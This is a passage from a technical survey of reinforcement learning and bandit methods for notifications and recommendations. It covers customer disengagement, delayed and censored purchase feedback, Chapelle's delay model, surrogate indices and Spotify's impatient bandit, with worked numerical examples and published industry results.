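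LinkedIn has since moved away from Q-learning. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang et al., 2025) reports that Q-learning runs on the same data could produce very different policies, and that adding more information to the state often made training unstable. LinkedIn's replacement, a *Decision Transformer*, turns the problem into ordinary prediction. It uses a user's recent states, actions and rewards to estimate the range of returns that might follow, then picks the action that went with a return at about the 70th percentile of that range in the log. In week-long tests, visits rose by 0.72% and notifications fell by 1.68% compared with conservative Q-learning. The new model also used more than ten times as many input features, so the method itself may explain only part of the improvement. A model that copies whatever preceded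 good results can also copy actions that succeeded by luck, which is one reason such methods don't guarantee finding the best policy.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Kuaishou trains a large model that generates recommendations directly. The model gets a reward of +1 if a user's watch time ranks in roughly the top quarter of that user's record for videos of similar length, and −1 if the user marks a video as disliked. In a week-long test against the previous version, time in the app rose by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on a lighter one. Kuaishou calls this reinforcement learning, but the reward is immediate, and the report acknowledges that the model does not directly optimise long-term value. Matveev and colleagues make a similar criticism of the OneRec family. A newer system described as reinforcement learning therefore does not necessarily account for later effects,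 such as orders lost the following month.

### Customers who leave while the system is learning

A platform has no record of a new customer's tastes, so it learns them by recommending products to her, and she may leave after an irrelevant one. Bastani, Harsha and colleagues analyse this problem in *Learning Personalized Product Recommendations with Customer Disengagement*. The usual theory of regret fixes the number of rounds in advance, so a bad recommendation wastes only one round, but if the customer can leave, the platform can lose all the remaining rounds as well.

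Some customers will dislike whatever the platform tries first, so every algorithm loses some of them. Bastani and colleagues prove that a standard bandit eventually loses every customer with probability one. It starts with products that are close to random for a new customer and never entirely stops exploring, so irrelevant recommendations keep accumulating. If each one has a 5% chance of making the customer leave, 36% of customers remain after 20 irrelevant recommendations and only 1% after 90. A greedy algorithm also does badly, because its estimates of a new customer's preferences are so poor that it ends up trying many products anyway.

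Bastani and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the actions before the customer arrives. The platform uses existing customers' records to pick a small, varied set of products that together suit most people, and the bandit explores only within that set. An app with 40 messages might allow only five for newcomers. They prove that a large fraction of customers then stay for the whole period, and that for those customers the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Customers with unusual tastes lose out, because the platform may never offer them the product they would have liked.

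The evidence that people behave this way is weaker than the theorem. It comes from seven email campaigns that an airline sent to 130,510 members of its loyalty scheme, with data from a client project at IBM, where one of the researchers works. Bastani and colleagues used clicks on the first five campaigns to score how relevant the last two were to each person. After controlling for the seventh campaign's own score, they found that a one-point higher score for the sixth was associated with about 6% higher odds of clicking on the seventh, compared with only 2% for a one-point higher score for the seventh itself. It is odd that the earlier email's score had the stronger association. The scores may partly reflect how readily a person clicks on anything, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

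Cao and Sun (2019), in *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue*, put a price on departure instead. In their model a customer accepts a message, skips it or leaves, and the company pays a cost c for each customer it loses. A message is worth sending only if

r u − c p (1 − u) > 0,

where r is the revenue from an acceptance, u the chance of acceptance and p the chance that a customer who doesn't accept will leave. Take a message that earns $4 from 5% of customers, with p at 1%. If a lost customer costs $15, the message is worth about 6 cents per send. If she costs $25, it loses about 4 cents, and the company should stay silent. The bandit learns u and p as it goes, but the company has to supply c.

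### Credit, simulators and the simpler alternative

Many practitioners doubt that a learner can assign credit over months. When a customer leaves after ninety messages, no record shows which of them caused it, and she may have left because she moved house. Q-learning partly addresses this by breaking the long wait into one-day steps. In the example, the long-term harm is easier to detect than the short-term gain. By the usual statistical standards, the app needs about 1,500 sends of each message to tell a 1% opt-out rate from a 0.2% rate, and about 6,700 to tell 0.05 orders from 0.04.

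This works because opting out is a recorded event that appears in the next state. If pressing messages only make a customer think less of the company, and she drifts away three months later, the next day's state doesn't record the damage and the learner can't take it into account. LinkedIn's week of training data could not have shown such an effect either. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that measuring engagement over a year would be expensive. A bandit's advantage over the usual messages can also shrink over time, as it did towards the end of an 11-month trial by Jeunen and colleagues, after marketers had stopped supplying new content. *Personalized Promotions in Practice* (2025) sets out a long-term discount policy that could not be tested because the partner company switched to offering every customer the biggest discount every day.

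A simulator avoids the wait, but it contains only the reactions that its builders put in. In *RecoMind*, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues at Pinterest (2025) trained a Q-learning system on simulated users whose reactions came from the company's existing prediction model. If that model has not learned that people tire of repetition, the simulated users will not tire of it. In a live test, the system still increased the number of videos watched for over ten seconds by 15.81%. That gain was within a single visit, where a model of immediate reactions is most likely to be right, so it is weak evidence of effects over months. At LinkedIn, Yuan and colleagues used a simulator only to check their methods and trained the deployed policy on real data.

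Fresh data from the new policy can correct some of the errors that come from training on a simulator or an old log. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system on Horizon, Facebook's reinforcement learning platform, that was first trained on the old system's log and then retrained daily on its own results. In live tests, it initially performed as well as the old system, then outperformed it as its own data accumulated. Kuaishou saw a similar effect with OneRec. Video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0% when OneRec learned from videos the old system had chosen, but they rose by 0.7% and 6.4% when the training data also included OneRec's own choices.

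Many teams prefer to keep a simple learner and give it a better reward. In the example, a bandit whose reward is the day's orders minus a penalty for each opt-out will choose the gentle message if the penalty is more than 1.25 orders. An opt-out actually loses between 5 and 20 orders, depending on what the app sends later, so even a rough guess at the penalty leads to the right choice. Spotify took a related approach by giving its podcast recommender a longer-term reward. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest argue in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) that reinforcement learning is hard to train and to carry over from one part of an app to another. They trained ordinary prediction models on what users did later in the session, such as saving images. For notifications, this raised weekly active users by about 0.11% compared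 with predicting immediate reactions only.

Rewards chosen by hand can go wrong too. When Wang and colleagues first penalised images that people opened and closed within a second, the overall figures improved, but longer measurement showed that users who were less active became less engaged. Shortening the cut-off to half a second for those users fixed the problem.

None of these live tests compares reinforcement learning with a bandit that has a good long-term reward. LinkedIn's first systems beat a baseline that applied a tuned threshold to predictions, Kuaishou's beat fixed weights found by search, and Pinterest's longer-term rewards beat immediate ones. The case for the simpler bandit is strongest when the harm is a single recorded event, such as an opt-out, whose cost the company can estimate. It is weaker when the effect of one message depends on others. For instance, a second message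 may be welcome after three quiet days but irritating after three busy ones, and a fixed penalty per message can't express that difference. A longer horizon also risks rewarding a policy for changing what customers want.

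## Late purchases that are counted as refusals

A reward that covers 30 days takes 30 days to measure, and the food-delivery app has to choose many messages before then. The *delay* of a reward is the time between the action and when the learner receives the result. According to *Display advertising* (2017), the delay between a click on an advertisement and a purchase can range from a few milliseconds to months.

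In the setting of *Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (2025), rewards are late but always arrive, and each can then be matched to the action that produced it. A survey that every customer answers within a week would work this way. The app can track which answers are outstanding and leave them out of its averages. This slows learning but doesn't bias it, unless happy and unhappy customers answer at different speeds. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) analyses that complication. If low rewards arrive sooner than high ones, the average so far is too low.

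Purchases are harder to handle because customers don't tell the app when they decide not to buy. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that the company can't tell whether a customer who hasn't bought will buy later or never. Recording an outcome as absent because it hasn't happened yet is called *censoring*. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example in which customers who are certain to buy after an infinite delay leave the same data as customers who will never buy. An algorithm can therefore distinguish a late purchase from no purchase only by assuming something about how long purchases take.

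Companies commonly set an *attribution window*, a fixed period after a message during which a purchase counts as its result. A customer who buys within the window gets a 1 in the log, and everyone else gets a permanent 0. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) notes that the window can be as long as 30 days. The window gives every record a final label, but a purchase made the day after it closes stays in the log as a refusal.

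The company also needs a rule for crediting purchases to messages. With one message a day and a seven-day window, each purchase falls within the windows of seven messages. Crediting the last message favours whatever the app sends just before people buy. Cheng (2026), in *Aligning AI System with Human Preference*, avoids choosing a message to credit by modelling each customer's purchase rate directly. The rate depends on how long ago the customer last saw an advertisement and on the time between the last two she saw. Cheng tested the method in simulations.

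### How the weaker message wins

Suppose the app sells a yearly membership and tries two messages. Message A offers $5 off to anyone who joins tonight, and 10% of customers join, all within a day. Message B explains how much a member saves over a year, and 15% eventually join, but most think about it first, so only 40% of them join within the app's seven-day window. The logged rate is 10% for A and 0.15 × 0.4 = 6% for B. The learner settles on A, and the company sells 50 fewer memberships per 1,000 customers than it would with B.

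More data makes the learner favour the wrong message more strongly. After 1,000 sends of each message, Thompson sampling would send B to only about one customer in 2,000. Extra exploration doesn't correct this, because late purchases after B would still be recorded as refusals.

Dropping the window and learning from every record immediately creates a different problem, because new messages then look worse than old ones. Suppose that 7% of B's eventual buyers join within a day and 89% within 30 days. If sends of B from a month ago show a join rate of 13%, yesterday's sends of the same message will show about 1%. A bandit may then abandon a new message before its buyers have had time to join.

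### Dividing by the share that has arrived

If 40% of B's buyers are known to join within seven days, the app can divide B's observed rate of 6% by 0.4 to recover the true rate of 15%. All of A's buyers join within seven days, so A's rate stays at 10%, below B's.

The same method works for records of different ages. Suppose the app sent B to 1,000 customers a week ago and to 2,000 yesterday. It expects to have seen 40% of the first group's purchases and 7% of the second's, so these sends are worth

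1,000 × 0.4 + 2,000 × 0.07 = 540

complete records. If 81 customers have joined so far, the estimated rate is 81 / 540 = 15%, whereas the raw log shows 2.7%.

The correction fails if the app uses one share for messages with different delays. When the app sends A and B equally often, 16 of every 25 eventual buyers (64%) join within the window. Dividing each message's observed rate by 0.64 gives 15.6% for A and 9.4% for B. Both figures are wrong. The learner still picks A, because dividing both rates by the same number doesn't change their order.

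Differences between customers cause similar errors. Suppose 15% of new customers and 15% of regulars eventually join after B, but only 20% of the new customers who join do so within the window, compared with 60% of the regulars who join. If the app corrects for delay using the average share of 40%, it estimates a rate of 7.5% for new customers and 22.5% for regulars. It may then stop sending B to new customers, even though they join just as often, only more slowly.

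Delays can also change over time. If news of a price rise makes people join sooner, so that 60% of B's buyers join within the window, the corrected rate rises to 22.5% even if no more people join in the end. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback*, by Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google (2021), reports all these difficulties in advertising, where delays differed between advertisers, had long tails, changed over time and often fitted no standard curve.

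The share of purchases that come promptly is itself hard to measure. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026, all employed by Kuaishou) shows why the obvious method, counting how many of this week's purchases followed a recent message, fails when traffic changes. Suppose half of all buyers purchase in the week of the message and half in the week after. If the app sends twice as many messages this week as last week, two thirds of this week's purchases will be prompt. If the app then uses two thirds as the share instead of one half, it will estimate a true purchase rate of 15% at about 11%.

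### Chapelle's delayed-feedback model

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) presents a model that estimates the purchase rate and the delay before a purchase together. Chapelle, who worked for the advertising company Criteo, tested it on real traffic logs.

Let p be the chance that a customer will ever buy. In the model, the delays of eventual buyers follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so a buyer who is still waiting is equally likely to buy the next day however long she has already waited. The chance that her delay is longer than e days is exp(−λe).

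A customer can have made no purchase by time e for two reasons. She may be someone who will never buy, which has probability 1 − p, or she may be a buyer whose delay is longer than e, which has probability p exp(−λe). These possibilities exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P(no purchase by time e) = 1 − p + p exp(−λe).

A purchase after a delay of d days has a probability density of pλ exp(−λd). The company trains the model by finding the values of p and λ that make the whole log of purchases and silences as likely as possible. Both values depend on the context, so the model can learn that some customers or messages have longer delays. After training, the company needs only p to predict purchases.

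For message B, a λ of 0.073 per day gives the 40% share at seven days and an average delay of about 14 days. The formula then puts the chance of no purchase by day seven at 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.94, which matches the 6% in the log. It also shows how likely a customer who hasn't joined is to do so later:

| Days since message B | Chance that she will still join |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 7 | 9.6% |
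| 30 | 1.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% |

Silence thus becomes gradually stronger evidence of a refusal. With an attribution window, it counts for everything on the day the window closes.

The model has trouble estimating p and λ separately from very recent data. Soon after a message is sent, the chance that a purchase has been recorded is close to pλe, so the log can be used to estimate only the product of p and λ. If 15% of customers accept one message after an average of 14 days, and 30% accept another after an average of 27 days, both messages will have led to purchases by about 1.1% of customers after one day. By day 30, the figures are 13% and 20%. Until then, the estimates depend largely on what the model learned from older messages.

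The exponential curve may also be wrong. Vernade and colleagues found a much longer tail in a later dataset from Criteo. If some customers take months to decide, a model that uses an average delay of two weeks will count them as refusals too early and underestimate p.

### Bandits that allow for delay

Chapelle's model predicts purchases but doesn't include a method for exploring. Vernade designed a bandit that does, and Manegueu and colleagues later described its assumptions: the delay distribution is known in advance and is the same for every action. The bandit can then count each send as a fraction of a complete record, as in the calculation with 540 records above.

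The later method of Vernade and colleagues doesn't require the delay distribution. It adapts LinUCB to ignore any purchase that arrives more than m rounds after the recommendation. The regression counts each recommendation as a 0 until a purchase arrives, and a larger uncertainty bonus allows for purchases still to come from the last m rounds.

The regression estimates each action's true purchase rate multiplied by τₘ, the share of purchases that arrive within the window. This is enough to choose the best action when τₘ is the same for every action. If 40% of purchases arrive in time after either message, true rates of 10% and 15% become estimates of 4% and 6%, and the better message still has the higher estimate. But in the membership example the shares are 100% and 40%, so the method would choose A. The method's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that the delay doesn't depend on the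 action.

Under that assumption, the regret bound over T rounds grows roughly as d√T / τₘ, where d is the number of features describing an action in its context. A window that catches 40% of purchases therefore makes the main term 2.5 times as large. A longer window catches more purchases but adds a term proportional to m to the bound. Vernade and colleagues suggest setting the window at twice the average delay, which guarantees catching at least half of all purchases. In a simulation of 3,000 rounds with an average delay of 500, a window of 100 rounds caught fewer than one purchase in five, and regret was still rising steadily at the end.

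Manegueu and colleagues let each action have its own delays. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, gives every action a further bonus in case purchases are still on the way, and the bonus shrinks as the number of sends grows. Even for the slowest action, the share of rewards still missing after m rounds must be below m^(−α) for some known α. Misjudging a slow action can greatly increase regret, and when α is below one half, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(1−α).

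This guarantee is weak for a busy app because the theory measures time in rounds, one per customer. With 1,000 customers a day, a week is 7,000 rounds. After that week, 60% of B's purchases are still missing, so α can be at most 0.06, and the worst-case regret grows almost as fast as the number of customers. The condition suits a slow stream of decisions with short delays much better.

Theorists are still relaxing these conditions. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, considers delays that depend on the reward and may be infinite, and reports that don't identify the round they came from. Han's guarantee holds even if no report from the best action ever arrives, but it depends on how long reports from the worse actions take to arrive.

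### Twitter's false negatives

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes Twitter's model for predicting clicks on video advertisements, which trained continuously on new data. Each showing of an advertisement entered the training data immediately as a non-click. If the user clicked later, the same showing entered again as a click, and the non-click record stayed.

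Suppose 100 people see an advertisement and 20 eventually click. The training data then contains 100 negatives and 20 positives, so the model learns a rate of 20 / 120, or 16.7%. In general, it learns a true rate p as

b = p / (1 + p).

A rate of 1% becomes 0.99%, but a rate of 50% becomes 33%. The formula never changes the order of the click rates, but it can change which advertisement wins, because advertising systems commonly multiply the predicted click rate by the price the advertiser pays per click. An advertisement with a 50% click rate at $1 is worth 50 cents per showing and should beat one with a 10% rate at $4, which is worth 40 cents. With the learned rates, their values become 33 and 36 cents, so the less valuable advertisement wins.

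Ktena and colleagues compared five *loss functions*, the formulas for prediction error that training minimises. They trained each on 668 million showings and tested the best ones live for a week, with 1% of traffic per method. The offline score in the table is the percentage by which a method reduces prediction error compared with always predicting the average click rate. All figures are for a neural network.

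| Loss function | Treatment of late clicks | Offline score | Revenue per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | keeps the false negative | 7.81 | baseline |
| Chapelle's | models the delay | 12.11 | no live test |
| Positive-unlabelled | reverses the false negative's effect when a click arrives | 13.57 | +37% before it failed |
| Weighted | gives clicks more weight and non-clicks less | 13.54 | +55% |
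| Calibrated | trains as usual, then converts b back to p | 13.58 | +54% |

The calibrated method converts the biased rate b to p = b / (1 − b), which turns 16.7% back into 20%. The weighted method weights each click by 1 + p and each non-click by (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the model's prediction. In the example, the 20 clicks count as 24 and the 100 non-clicks as 96, so the rate is again 20%. The positive-unlabelled method became unstable after two days of live use.

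The 55% gain is relative to training with no correction, so it mostly measures how much damage the false negatives had done. The test also ignored advertisers' budgets, which would limit the extra revenue in normal use. But clicks on the advertisements rose by 23%, so the model was probably choosing better ones.

These corrections suit clicks better than memberships because they assume that each positive record has already arrived to balance its false negative. On the day after a launch, message B has nearly all of its negatives but only 7% of its positives, and b / (1 − b) can't account for purchases that haven't happened yet. Ktena and colleagues acknowledge the timing problem and suggest weights that depend on the age of a record.

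### Fresh labels or complete ones

Twitter didn't wait for clicks before updating its model because advertising campaigns and user behaviour changed quickly, and even a five-minute delay could hurt the model's performance badly. Waiting would have made the labels more accurate, but they would have described earlier campaigns and behaviour. The food-delivery app faces the same choice over a longer period. The table shows what it can learn from 1,000 sends of B, assuming it knows the share of purchases to expect at each age.

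| Wait before using a record | Share of purchases seen | Corrected rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 15% | ±9.0 points |
| 7 days | 40% | 15% | ±3.7 points |
| 30 days | 89% | 15% | ±2.4 points |

Waiting 30 days gives the most precise estimate from a fixed number of sends, but it describes customers as they were a month ago. The estimate may be wrong if a competitor has halved its prices since then. Day-old records would reflect the change sooner, but an app that uses them needs about 14 times as many sends to get the same margin of error.

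One solution is to divide the wait into parts and learn about each part as soon as it is complete. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja and colleagues did this at Google in 2021, and Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, use a newer version. A membership model of this kind could have one part for the first seven days and another for days 8 to 30. The first trains on all sends at least a week old, and the second on sends at least a month old. The second part uses only customers who didn't buy in the first week, so it learns the chance of buying later given no purchase so far. For B, these chances are 6% and 7.8%, and together they give

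1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.078) = 13.3%

within 30 days. If customers start responding differently, the first part can begin to adjust after a week, while the second stays out of date for a month.

Tejera Vicente and colleagues tested their method on past data from Criteo and a private marketing company. The method predicted about as well as an established one that reweights fresh records to allow for missing purchases. Splitting the wait into parts leaves fewer purchases to learn from in each part, so they also train the model to predict engagement, which comes early and is more plentiful.

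Kuaishou's TWICE uses separate models for purchases and delays. The first estimates the chance of a purchase within 30 days. It trains on each click once, an hour later, by multiplying its 30-day estimate by the share of purchases expected within that hour and comparing the product with whether the customer has bought by then. The second model learns the delays from purchases as they arrive. To avoid errors from changing traffic, it accounts for how many clicks the system received at each earlier time and how likely those clicks were to lead to purchases.

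Li, Sha and colleagues compared TWICE with earlier methods on 15.6 million clicks from Criteo and 174 million from Kuaishou. Training on uncorrected hour-old labels gives a larger prediction error than training on complete labels, and they measured how much of this gap each method closed. Chapelle's model closed 24% of the gap on Criteo's data and 5% on Kuaishou's. The best of the other earlier methods closed about 70% on both, and TWICE closed about 90%.

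They also ran a live test for eight days on a tenth of Kuaishou's traffic, and waited for the 30-day window to close before calculating the results. Revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and Kuaishou then adopted TWICE for all its traffic. These gains are much smaller than Twitter's, but the system that TWICE replaced already corrected for delay. TWICE assumes that delays are stable and are the same for all buyers within a group, which is defined by ten facts such as device and type of advertiser. A sudden sale that makes people buy sooner would violate that assumption.

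Some outcomes involve a second delay after the purchase. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026) deals with purchases that customers don't return for a refund. The label for this outcome can change twice, from 0 to 1 when the customer buys and back to 0 if she returns the item. A model that treats every purchase as final will overestimate the value of the messages that lead to the most returns.

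## Early signs used in place of late outcomes

A customer who hasn't yet bought a membership may already have shown signs of whether she will, for example by reading the terms twice or muting the app. A company can use such signs to forecast the late outcome and train its bandit on the forecast. But a model that forecasts customers' behaviour accurately can still give a wrong estimate of how much a message changes that behaviour.

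### Surrogates and correlates

Suppose that customers who order in the week after a message place an average of 10 orders over 90 days, while those who don't order that week place 2. A new message then gets 5 more customers in every 100 to order in the first week. Based on these averages, the estimated gain is 5 × (10 − 2) = 40 orders per 100 customers over the 90 days. This overstates the gain because most people who order in any given week already order often, and the message hasn't made anyone a frequent customer. If each extra first-week order leads to one more order later, the true gain is 5 × 2 = 10 orders.

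First-week orders are a good *correlate* of 90-day orders here, but they are not a *surrogate*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, define a surrogate by a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice proposed for clinical trials in 1989:

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X),

where Y is the late outcome, S the early signals, X what the company knew beforehand and W the action. Once the company knows a customer's early signals, knowing which message she received should not improve its forecast. In the example it would, because a first-week order after the new message is more likely to come from someone who rarely orders.

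Early signals give a misleading forecast of an action's late effect when a hidden cause, such as a liking for takeaway food, raises both early and late orders. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that such a cause breaks Prentice's condition even when the early signals carry the action's whole effect. The forecast then overestimates the effect. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, the early measure rises while the late outcome falls. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, gives the example of free time, which makes people more active both this week and in six months. Participants from media platforms doubted that anyone could ever remove this influence from their data.

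### The surrogate index

A single early signal rarely meets the condition, so Athey and colleagues combine several. Their method needs two data sets. The older one contains early signals and late outcomes but need not record which action each person received. The newer one comes from an experiment too recent to have late outcomes.

1. In the old data, the company fits a model that predicts the late outcome from the early signals and the customer's features. The prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the *surrogate index*.
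2. It calculates this prediction for every customer in the new experiment.
3. It subtracts the average prediction in the control group from the average in the group that received the new action.

With a linear model, this means multiplying each early effect by its weight and adding the results. Suppose the weights fitted to the old data are 5 for each first-week order and 2 for saving a restaurant as a favourite. If a new message adds 0.02 first-week orders per customer and gets another 5% of customers to save a restaurant, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2 orders per customer.

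The estimate is right if the experiment assigned actions at random and two further assumptions hold. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early signals together. *Comparability* means that the same signals and features imply the same late outcome in the old data and the new.

Athey and colleagues use smaller school classes as an example of how surrogacy can fail. Smaller classes may raise adult earnings partly through skills that test scores don't capture, and an index built on test scores would miss that part of the effect. The food-delivery app would have the same problem if its index counted first-week orders but not muted notifications.

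Clickbait breaks comparability. If all the old advertisements were informative, a click in the old data usually meant interest in the product. A clickbait advertisement collects clicks from people who aren't interested in it, and those clicks count as much in the index as the old ones. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on the website, which clickbait is less likely to raise. A company can also break comparability by trying to raise the index itself. One workshop participant described a team that finds a link between activity at 7 days and at 60 days, then sends a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer has the same relationship to activity on day 60.

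*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) considers a retailer that is testing marketing emails and must decide before any outcomes from the current test are complete. A model fitted on an earlier group of customers applies to the current test only if the customers and their early signals are similar, the link between signals and outcome is stable, and the emails work in similar ways. These conditions are hard to meet for a learner designed to try new messages.

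The two datasets alone can't show whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome. Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the early measurements end, which violates surrogacy by definition. For example, if an app adopts a policy of sending pressing messages every day, the first week's signals can't include a customer's reaction to the message on day 40.

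### Checks against real late outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-assistance programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside county, a randomised trial had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They hid the late outcomes for Riverside, fitted the index on 13,725 people in three other places, and tried to recover the 6.4-point effect from early data.

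| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the first six quarters forward would have given an estimate nearly twice the true figure. The index came close to the true figure because its model had learned from the other places how well an early job predicts later employment.

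The comparability assumption failed its test. Among people with the same record over the first six quarters, those in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than those elsewhere. A gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, which may be why the estimate was still accurate. The result also depends heavily on the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

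*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study from inside Netflix, compared an index based on 14 days of data with results measured over 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always reporting "no effect" would have matched those. Of the changes that would have been launched using the index, 79% also passed at 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all the changes that passed at 63 days. None of the changes selected using the index proved significantly harmful. The test was fairly easy, since the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

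Netflix's index used only early values of the outcome itself. The workshop's participants agreed that such a simple index is often hard to beat, except for rare, one-off events such as travel bookings, where the company needs other signs of intent. Yearly memberships fall under the same exception.

Other checks gave mixed results. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a policy trained on an index of 18-month revenue improved on existing practice, while policies trained directly on the first one to six months of revenue showed no detectable improvement. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, compared index estimates with the actual results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The estimates tended to be too low. Early measures that miss some of the ways a programme helps would produce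 underestimates, whereas a hidden common cause usually produces overestimates. A company therefore can't assume it knows whether its index estimates will be too high or too low.

### The impatient bandit

A surrogate index gives one forecast at a fixed time, such as the end of the first week. But a bandit makes choices every day, and each day brings more information about its earlier choices. *Progressive feedback* is partial information about a late outcome that arrives bit by bit before the outcome is complete. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a bandit that uses this feedback to recommend new podcasts at Spotify, where four of the five authors have worked. The paper builds on a shorter one of the same title by McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023).

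Spotify wants to recommend shows that people keep listening to. When someone first tries a show, the system starts recording whether they listen to it each day for 60 days, counting that first day. The reward is the number of days on which they listened. A listener who tries a show and never returns scores 1, and one who listens every Monday scores 9. Spotify had already benefited from using this reward, but a show's first complete record takes 60 days, and the system could learn nothing about a new release until then.

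The impatient bandit keeps a belief about each show in the form of a 60-number curve, which gives the share of the show's listeners who will listen on each day. Before a show has any listeners, the belief comes from past shows and has three parts:

- µ is the average curve of past shows.
- Σ describes how shows differ from one another, including how strongly a high share on day 5 goes with a high share on day 50.
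- V describes how individual listeners vary around their show's curve.

When the first days of a listener's record arrive, the bandit updates the whole curve, including the days that nobody has reached yet:

new µ = µ + Σ₁ (Σ₂ + V₂)⁻¹ (z − µ₂).

Here z is the part of the record seen so far, and µ₂ is the bandit's earlier estimate for those days. Σ₂ and V₂ are the parts of Σ and V that cover the same days, and Σ₁ links those days to all 60. A similar formula gives the reduced uncertainty. Both formulas assume bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which is wrong for a single record of ones and zeros. McDonald and colleagues explain that this does little harm because the bandit is estimating averages over many listeners, which have close to bell-shaped distributions.

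A version with two numbers instead of 60 shows how it works. Suppose past shows averaged 1.5 listening days per listener in the first ten days and 3 in all 60. Across shows, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 1.5, and the correlation is 0.8, so the covariance is 0.8 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.36. A new show's first 100 listeners average 2.0 days in their first ten. If chance differences between listeners add 0.01 to the variance of 0.09, the forecast for 60 days becomes

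3 + 0.36 / (0.09 + 0.01) × (2.0 − 1.5) = 4.8 days.

The standard deviation of the forecast falls from 1.5 to about 1.0. With a million listeners instead of 100, it would still be 0.9, because shows with identical first ten days can differ later. More recommendations can't remove that uncertainty, so the bandit has to wait for data from later days.

The bandit then applies Thompson sampling. For each recommendation, it draws one curve at random from its probability distribution for each show, totals each curve over the 60 days, and recommends the show with the highest total. Against an established show known to average 4.5 days, the new show in the example would be recommended about 62% of the time. A show with no listeners yet would be recommended 16% of the time, enough to start collecting data. McDonald and colleagues chose Thompson sampling partly because it handles delay well. Until new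 results arrive, a method such as LinUCB keeps making the same choice in the same context, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices over all the shows that could plausibly be best.

### What the early days are worth

Zhang and colleagues measure how useful the partial records are with the *value of progressive feedback*. It is a *mutual information*, which means the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

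VoPF = I(average reward; all records so far | complete records only).

This quantity measures how much the unfinished records add to what is already known from the finished ones about a show's average reward. With Gaussian beliefs, it equals half the logarithm of the ratio between the variance without the unfinished records and the variance with them. In the example, no record is complete yet, so the variance is 1.5² without the early days and about 0.98² with them. If the 100 listeners are everyone who has received a recommendation so far, the value is ½ ln(2.25 / 0.95), or 0.43.

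In its simplest form, their main theorem bounds a day's regret by e^(−VoPF) times the bound for a bandit that waits for complete records, apart from a small rounding term. In the example this factor is 0.65. The bandit would do as well as if there were no delay if the early signal predicted the reward perfectly, but if the signal were unrelated to the reward, VoPF would be zero and the bandit would gain nothing from it.

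Before any record is complete, an early signal with a correlation of ρ across shows can't reduce the factor below √(1 − ρ²), even with unlimited listeners. This limit is 0.6 for a correlation of 0.8 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5, so an early signal that is moderately correlated with the target outcome will speed up learning only slightly. A company can estimate the limit from past data before it builds anything, and use it to compare candidate signals.

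### Simulations with Spotify's records

Zhang and colleagues tested the bandit on 8.77 million real listening records, collected between September 2021 and May 2022. They fitted the starting belief on 200 shows and simulated recommendations for 200 later ones. For these later shows, forecasts were already fairly accurate after ten days of data.

They compared four bandits, all using Thompson sampling and the same fitted belief. The first learned only from whether the listener came back the day after trying the show. The second waited for complete records, and the third was the impatient bandit. The fourth, an "oracle", received all 60 days of data at once and so provided a benchmark for the best possible result.

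The day-two bandit's regret rose throughout, because the shows that bring people back the next day do not always keep them for two months. The waiting bandit did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The impatient bandit's regret was only slightly above the oracle's.

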